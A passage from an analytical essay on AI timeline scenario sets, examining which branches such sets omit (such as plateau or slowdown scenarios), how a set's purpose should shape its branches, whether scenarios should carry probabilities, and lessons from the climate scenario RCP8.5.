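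Its reason was that the strategic question for health and care is how the country deploys, governs and gains from advanced AI, "not whether advanced AI will exist". It considered the three scenarios most relevant because advanced AI would put the whole system under pressure and expose difficult trade-offs.

This is a sound reason if the aim is to find out what advanced AI would do to hospitals and care homes. Scenarios in which AI changes less would reveal less about that, and a department with limited time can reasonably concentrate on the most demanding ones. AI has progressed since the scenarios came out, so high capability is now a safer assumption.

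The department also aimed to test whether current strategies are robust, and this is a poor reason for leaving the slowdowns out of that test. The three capability trajectories leave open whether AI becomes highly capable by 2030. Leaving the slowdowns out also narrowed the uncertainties that the department did want to study.

| Uncertainty the department kept | Scores in all five scenarios | Scores in the chosen three |
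|---|---|---|
| Distribution and access | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Security | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Adoption | 1 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Global cooperation | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

The department wanted to examine how deeply the health system would adopt AI, but all three of its scenarios assume high adoption across the economy. It did not use Slow Burn, in which public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare and few health workers lose their jobs to it. The department also asked whether Britain should build or buy its AI, and whether it might become locked in to particular suppliers. Open Frontier, which it also left out, would have suited both questions well because many companies and countries compete in it and cheap open models are widely available. The department may have restored some of this variety when it rewrote the scenarios for health.

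The missing scenarios matter most for plans that depend on AI succeeding. If the department trained fewer doctors because it expected AI to do some of their work, the damage would come if AI fell short or hospitals couldn't use it. None of the three scenarios is a good test of that. Adding Slow Burn would have required one more round of analysis, and the Government Office for Science recommends stress-testing policies against all five scenarios.

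When both the builders and the users of a scenario set leave out branches, the omissions add up. The office left out a plateau scenario, and the department then left out the slowdown scenarios. In the slowest remaining scenario, AI can by 2030 do most of what a remote worker does.

### The same advisers, different branches

Many of the people behind these sets know one another's work, and Hobbs wasn't the only one to work on several of them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, advised the Centre for Future Generations and the team behind the second British set. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Jonas Sandbrink of Britain's AI Security Institute, which later helped produce the British set.

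The Centre for Future Generations asked the *AI 2027* team for informal feedback. It also joined the AI Scenarios Network, a study group founded by Convergence Analysis, whose members met regularly to criticise each other's scenarios. The Centre usually capped each year's largest training run at *AI 2027*'s projection, so a project with short timelines influenced the figures in all of its scenarios, including "The Plateau".

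The sets share data as well as people. The OECD and British sets both rely on METR's measurements of task length, and an error in those would affect both. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much such overlap reduces the evidence. If n sets have an average correlation of ρ between their choices, they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With seven sets and a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the result is 7 ÷ 2.8 = 2.5.

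But sets that share advisers still differ. Hobbs worked on two sets with a plateau and one without. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who expect short timelines, advised the Centre for Future Generations, and its set still includes a plateau. The acknowledgements don't record who argued for which branch, but an adviser's presence isn't enough to predict which branches a set includes. An author with the final say can have much more influence, as when *AI 2027* took its date from its lead author's forecast.

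### Telling bias from evidence

On two questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, experts expected slower progress than skilled forecasters from outside the field. If expertise mainly selected for optimism, experts should have expected faster progress.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
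| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not reported |

The institute's expert panel includes economists and policy researchers, so it is a broader group than the people who build AI or write scenarios about it. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. A scenario set written by those leaders would therefore probably have earlier dates than one written by the panel.

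The company leaders are not necessarily the biased ones. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though somewhat too optimistic, and that they know most about the next generation of systems. The public, which expects later dates, has a worse record on at least one question. Asked how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, the median member of the public answered three hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

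Asking the same people again is a good way to separate a change of mind from a change in who is answering. After nine months, the institute repeated its question about AI's rank on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040 and compared only people who had answered both times. The average forecast rose by 0.20 levels among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. These rises are consistent with learning from events, but publicity about AI could also have contributed, and they don't show whether the original forecasts were biased.

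Evidence and discussion don't remove every difference between groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts exchange arguments for four months. Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk at the end. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. A scenario builder's choice of individuals therefore matters, even within a single institution.

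A direct test would ask a random sample of AI researchers for a timeline distribution, forecasts of some events due within a year or two, and whether they had published a scenario or wanted to. If those who publish expect AI earlier than equally knowledgeable colleagues who don't, willingness to publish is selecting for early dates. If the early group's short-term forecasts are also more accurate, its dates may reflect better information, but if those forecasts are regularly too early, bias is the more likely explanation. Either way, accuracy over a year or two is only weak evidence about 2045.

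To test whether the choice of authors affects which branches appear, researchers could give the same evidence, horizon and number of stories to several teams, some made up of people who expect advanced AI early and others of people who expect it late. If the early teams left out plateaus much more often than the late teams, the choice of authors would be responsible. If all the teams left them out, the evidence or the instructions would more likely be the cause.

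Scenario builders could easily provide some of this information by publishing the scenarios they discard. GO-Science's experts chose five scenarios from a shortlist of 13. A list of the other eight, with the votes for each, would show whether the experts tended to reject the slower ones.

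## How should the purpose of a set decide its branches?

Whether leaving out a branch is a mistake depends on the set's purpose. Builders mostly write AI scenarios to convey a forecast, warn of a danger, stress-test a policy, or divide effort among projects. A set that suits one of these purposes can be poorly suited to another.

### Four purposes

A scenario set meant to convey a forecast has to cover every outcome the forecaster thinks possible, including "never", and give each a probability. Without probabilities, readers learn only the forecast's range. Leaving out a branch also inflates the others. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a short branch, 40% to a medium one, 25% to a long one and 15% to a plateau. If the set has no plateau, readers will divide 100% among the other three, raising the short branch to 23.5%.

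A scenario set meant as a warning needs only the dangerous branch, since readers can compare it with whatever they already expect. The branch doesn't have to be likely. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, health regulators and national security planners routinely focus on risks they consider much less than 1% likely. The builder should still give a rough probability. The report warns that users may greatly overestimate the chance of an extreme scenario, because it is vivid or because they assume that builders include only likely events.

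Warnings also lose their caveats easily. In 2002, a planning office at the US Department of Defense asked Global Business Network, the consulting firm Peter Schwartz co-founded, for a scenario of abrupt climate change. The firm described a plausible worst case in which sudden cooling and drought produced 400 million migrants between 2010 and 2020. It acknowledged that this stretched the limits of plausibility. A few weeks after the report came out in 2004, the London Observer claimed to have obtained it secretly and used it to criticise American climate policy.

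A stress test is meant to find conditions in which a policy fails, so it needs the branches most likely to break that policy. An official who finds that a staffing plan collapses if AI stalls has learned something useful, however likely a stall is, and needs a probability only when deciding how much to spend on a remedy. Omitting a branch does more harm in a stress test than in a warning, because a policy that nobody tested against a stall looks as sound as one that passed. The health department took that risk when it left out both slowdown scenarios.

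Scenarios also have to leave out the policy they are used to test. *Global-Change Scenarios* points out that scenarios which assume strict emissions cuts can't support a decision that such cuts are unnecessary. Similarly, a set that drops the short branch because it assumes governments will regulate AI can't be used to argue against regulation. The Government Office for Science avoids this circularity by leaving British government intervention out of its scenarios.

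People with no influence over the policy can reasonably ignore some branches. A port manager, for example, has to adapt to whatever the climate does, but may ignore emissions so high that governments would probably act to reduce them. A hospital manager could treat the most extreme AI branches the same way, but a minister deciding whether to regulate AI could not.

Dividing effort among projects is the most demanding purpose. The branches must cover all the possibilities, as in a forecast, because any branch the builder leaves out gets no projects. Their boundaries must fall where projects stop being useful, and each branch needs an estimate of its leverage as well as a probability. Shah and colleagues needed only plausibility to put quick safety measures first, but a research director can't use plausibility alone to decide whether slower measures, which might offer stronger theoretical guarantees,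 should get a tenth of the budget or half.

### Three policies against four branches

This example shows how much a choice can depend on the branches. A government is deciding how to prepare its public services for AI. It could borrow heavily now to build data centres and retrain staff (the crash programme), start small and expand as AI improves (the staged programme), or wait. The payoffs are invented and measured in arbitrary points, and the probabilities are those used above.

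| Policy | Short (20%) | Medium (40%) | Long (25%) | Plateau (15%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 10 | 8 | 2 | −10 | 4.20 |
| Staged programme | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4.45 |
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.25 |

The crash programme does best if AI arrives early. In the long branch, its equipment is obsolete before anyone needs it, and in the plateau the government is left with the debt. The expected value is each payoff multiplied by its probability and added up, which for the staged programme is

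0.20 × 4 + 0.40 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 0 = 4.45.

The staged programme therefore wins, though only narrowly.

A government that doesn't trust the probabilities can choose by regret instead. A policy's regret in a branch is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff that any of the policies achieves there. In the plateau, the best payoff is 3, from waiting, so the crash programme's regret is 3 − (−10) = 13.

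| Policy | Short | Medium | Long | Plateau | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 0 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Staged programme | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Wait | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose worst regret is smallest, which is again the staged programme. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend this rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. Savage's rule is one of several for choosing without probabilities, a problem that the mathematician John Milnor analysed axiomatically in *Games Against Nature* (1951).

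Now remove the plateau. The other three probabilities rise to add up to 100%, and both rules change their answer.

| Policy | Expected value without the plateau | Worst regret without the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 6.7 | 3 |
| Staged programme | 5.2 | 6 |
| Wait | 2.1 | 10 |

The crash programme is now clearly better on both measures, although neither the policies nor the prospects for AI have changed. An official who saw only these three branches could not tell that the decision was close.

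The expected-value rule favours the staged programme only if the plateau's probability is above about 13%, so someone using it who thinks a plateau is 5% likely should choose the crash programme even with the plateau in the set. The regret rule would favour the staged programme even if the chance of a plateau were one in a million. Because it ignores probabilities, a far-fetched branch can determine the choice, so somebody still has to judge which branches are plausible enough to include.

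Regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose the government adds a fourth policy that pays off only if progress stalls, with payoffs of −10, −5, 0 and 12. Its worst regret is 20, so the government would not choose it under this rule. But adding it raises the best payoff in the plateau from 3 to 12, which increases the staged programme's worst regret to 12. The government would then choose to wait.

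Adding a second short-timeline story has no such effect unless the policies fare differently in it than in the first. If the payoffs are the same, dividing the 20% between the two stories leaves every expected value unchanged, and repeating a column of payoffs can't change any policy's worst regret.

Telling the same future twice also matters if readers treat every story as equally likely. With the original four stories at 25% each, the staged programme averages 3.75 and the crash programme 2.5. With five stories at 20% each, the recommended policy changes to the crash programme, which averages 4.0 against 3.8 for the staged programme.

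### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published emissions scenarios without probabilities. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that many later users who needed probabilities estimated them by counting the scenarios, or assumed that every level of emissions within the range was equally likely.

Scenario planners had been arguing since the 1970s about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009) traces the objection to using them back to Herman Kahn, whose scenarios of nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s were deliberately hypothetical. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric attached probabilities to four scenarios for the American consumer market. Pierre Wack's team at Shell refused to, and Wilson later adopted Wack's approach.

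Their followers argued that probabilities make a plausible story look like a prediction and imply more precision than anyone has. They shared Schwartz's fear that probabilities draw attention to the most likely scenario, even though the least likely one may bring the greatest threat or opportunity. They also argued that teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how likely each one is, so asking for probabilities can destroy the consensus that the exercise was meant to build.

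Millett replies that executives don't treat scenarios equally even without probabilities. They favor the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishful thinking. With probabilities, they have to face likely scenarios they dislike and explain assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken. Millett had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with a method in which experts assign a starting probability to each outcome of up to 24 factors and software adjusts the probabilities for how the factors affect one another. That is a lot of experience, but he helped develop the method and doesn't compare results with and without probabilities. His answer on whether to use probabilities is "Yes, when...", and the main conditions are enough time and money and managers who are comfortable with the numbers.

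A more technical objection is that probabilities require a complete list of outcomes that can't overlap. Some AI sets don't meet this requirement. The Government Office for Science says that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future could move from one to another, so their percentages wouldn't have to add up to 100. Arrival dates don't have this problem, because the first crossing of a stated threshold happens in one year or never, and so falls into exactly one branch if the branches cover all the years.

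*The siren call of probability* (Derbyshire, 2017) objects that probabilities based on observed frequencies have well-known drawbacks as a guide to the future. Transformative AI has no past arrivals to count, so any probability of its arrival is a judgement. But a forecaster can express greater uncertainty by widening the distribution, and readers who aren't given a distribution are left to make up their own.

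Climate researchers had the same dispute in *Nature*. *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) argued that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Two months later, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess the most likely one. The builders of the IPCC's scenarios called the six main ones "equally sound" and said this did not mean equally likely, but they did not explain what it did mean.

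*Global-Change Scenarios* reaches a sensible compromise on probabilities. It finds the case for them strongest when a scenario's main output is one quantity, such as emissions over time, and weakest when the scenario is a complex, largely qualitative story. The case also gets stronger as the audience grows, because a builder can explain a scenario in person to a few officials, while a large readership has to interpret it alone. The IPCC's scenarios began as stories, but most people used only their emissions figures.

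By this standard, AI timeline sets should include probabilities, since an arrival date is a single number and the sets are public. Each probability applies only to a range of dates, so a builder can say that arrival between 2031 and 2045 is 40% likely without claiming to know the chance that China leads by then.

Publishing a probability may also change the behaviour it describes. If a government reads that early arrival is 40% likely and slows AI development as a result, the forecast will look wrong. This matters mainly for sets written for the few governments that could slow AI, and a persuasive story without a number could have the same effect. Builders can address this by stating what the probability assumes about policy, as the AI Futures Project does when it forecasts dates assuming development at full speed.

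### A worst case read as "business as usual"

The best-documented confusion between purposes in climate research involves RCP8.5, a 2011 scenario in which coal use rises about fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. RealClimate (2026) traces the high-end scenarios to 2007, when the IPCC wanted its set to cover the range that researchers had already published. Hausfather, Peters and Forster put RCP8.5 at around the 90th percentile of scenarios with no new climate policy in *On the death of RCP8.5*. The scenario was useful for exploring how the climate would respond to extreme emissions, but it was never the expected outcome if governments adopted no new climate policy.

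Many people nonetheless presented it as the most likely "business as usual" future. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenario and the climate scientists who used it. The modellers knew where it lay in their distribution, but the climate scientists received the data without that information.

Mistaking RCP8.5 for the old forecast distorts estimates of progress as well as of danger. Expected warming by 2100 is about 1.7°C lower in the new medium scenario than in RCP8.5, and someone who made this mistake would credit policy and technology with the whole difference. The improvement is about 0.7°C when measured from the average of the old scenarios without new policy.

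Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. But Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, defended RCP8.5 as "neither problematic nor misleading". Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, replaced the scenario set and judged the old high emissions implausible because of cheaper renewables, new climate policies and recent emissions.

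President Trump announced in May 2026 that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that the IPCC doesn't develop or own climate scenarios and had published no such admission. RealClimate adds that researchers had planned for years to replace the old scenarios, as they do for each new round of climate modelling. Retiring a worst case is routine, but that is hard to explain to people who have heard for a decade that it was the forecast. *AI 2027* had a milder version of this problem when newspapers compared its authors' new median forecasts with the year in its title.

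Hausfather helped to write the 2020 criticism, the 2026 history and the factcheck, so these aren't independent accounts. But Pielke, one of his opponents, agrees about the misuse. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), Pielke writes that the misuse began early and snowballed because nobody corrected it, and he complains that it is happening again. In September, Hausfather and a co-author called the new scenarios "forecasts" in The New York Times. They linked to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, which describes them as a handful of scenarios spanning a wide range of plausible outcomes.

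The new set rightly keeps an extreme branch, a High scenario in which governments roll back climate policy and the world warms by about 3.3°C by 2100. Even the medium scenario has about a 2% chance of 4°C or more, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. An AI set also needs extreme branches if people will use it for stress tests, and those branches will need replacing as evidence arrives. The slow scenario AI Disappoints went out of date, much as the high-emissions RCP8.5 did.

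### What a builder should disclose

Van Vuuren and colleagues offer a good model for disclosure, although they decline to give probabilities because these depend on choices that researchers don't widely share. They give the design rule for each scenario, such as "as high as plausible" for the highest. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, which they admit is a subjective judgement. They expect the scenarios at either end to be less likely than those in between, and acknowledge that the future may fall outside the range.

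The branches of an AI timeline set are ranges of dates, so its builders should publish the probability distribution behind them, along with the forecaster's name, the date of the forecast, the threshold being forecast, the assumed policies and the chance of "never". They should also give the boundary years, so that a reader who disagrees with the forecast can calculate new weights for the branches. If they chose the branches without a distribution, they should say so, because readers will otherwise infer one from the number of stories.

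Each branch should include its percentile and purpose, even if the introduction already gives them, because readers rarely use a whole set. Of the IPCC's 40 scenarios from 2000, six became the main ones, and most later studies used two or three. Someone who copies only the short-timeline branch into a briefing should also copy its percentile and purpose.

Finally, the builder should list the branches left out and give the reason for each. If the reason is "we think it very unlikely", readers can dispute the forecast. If it is "it wouldn't test this policy", the reason no longer applies when someone uses the set for another policy. If it is "we had room for only three", readers can write the missing branch themselves. For the government in the example, one sentence would have been enough: "We give a lasting plateau 15% and left it out for lack of space, so any plan that depends on AI improving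 should be tested against one."
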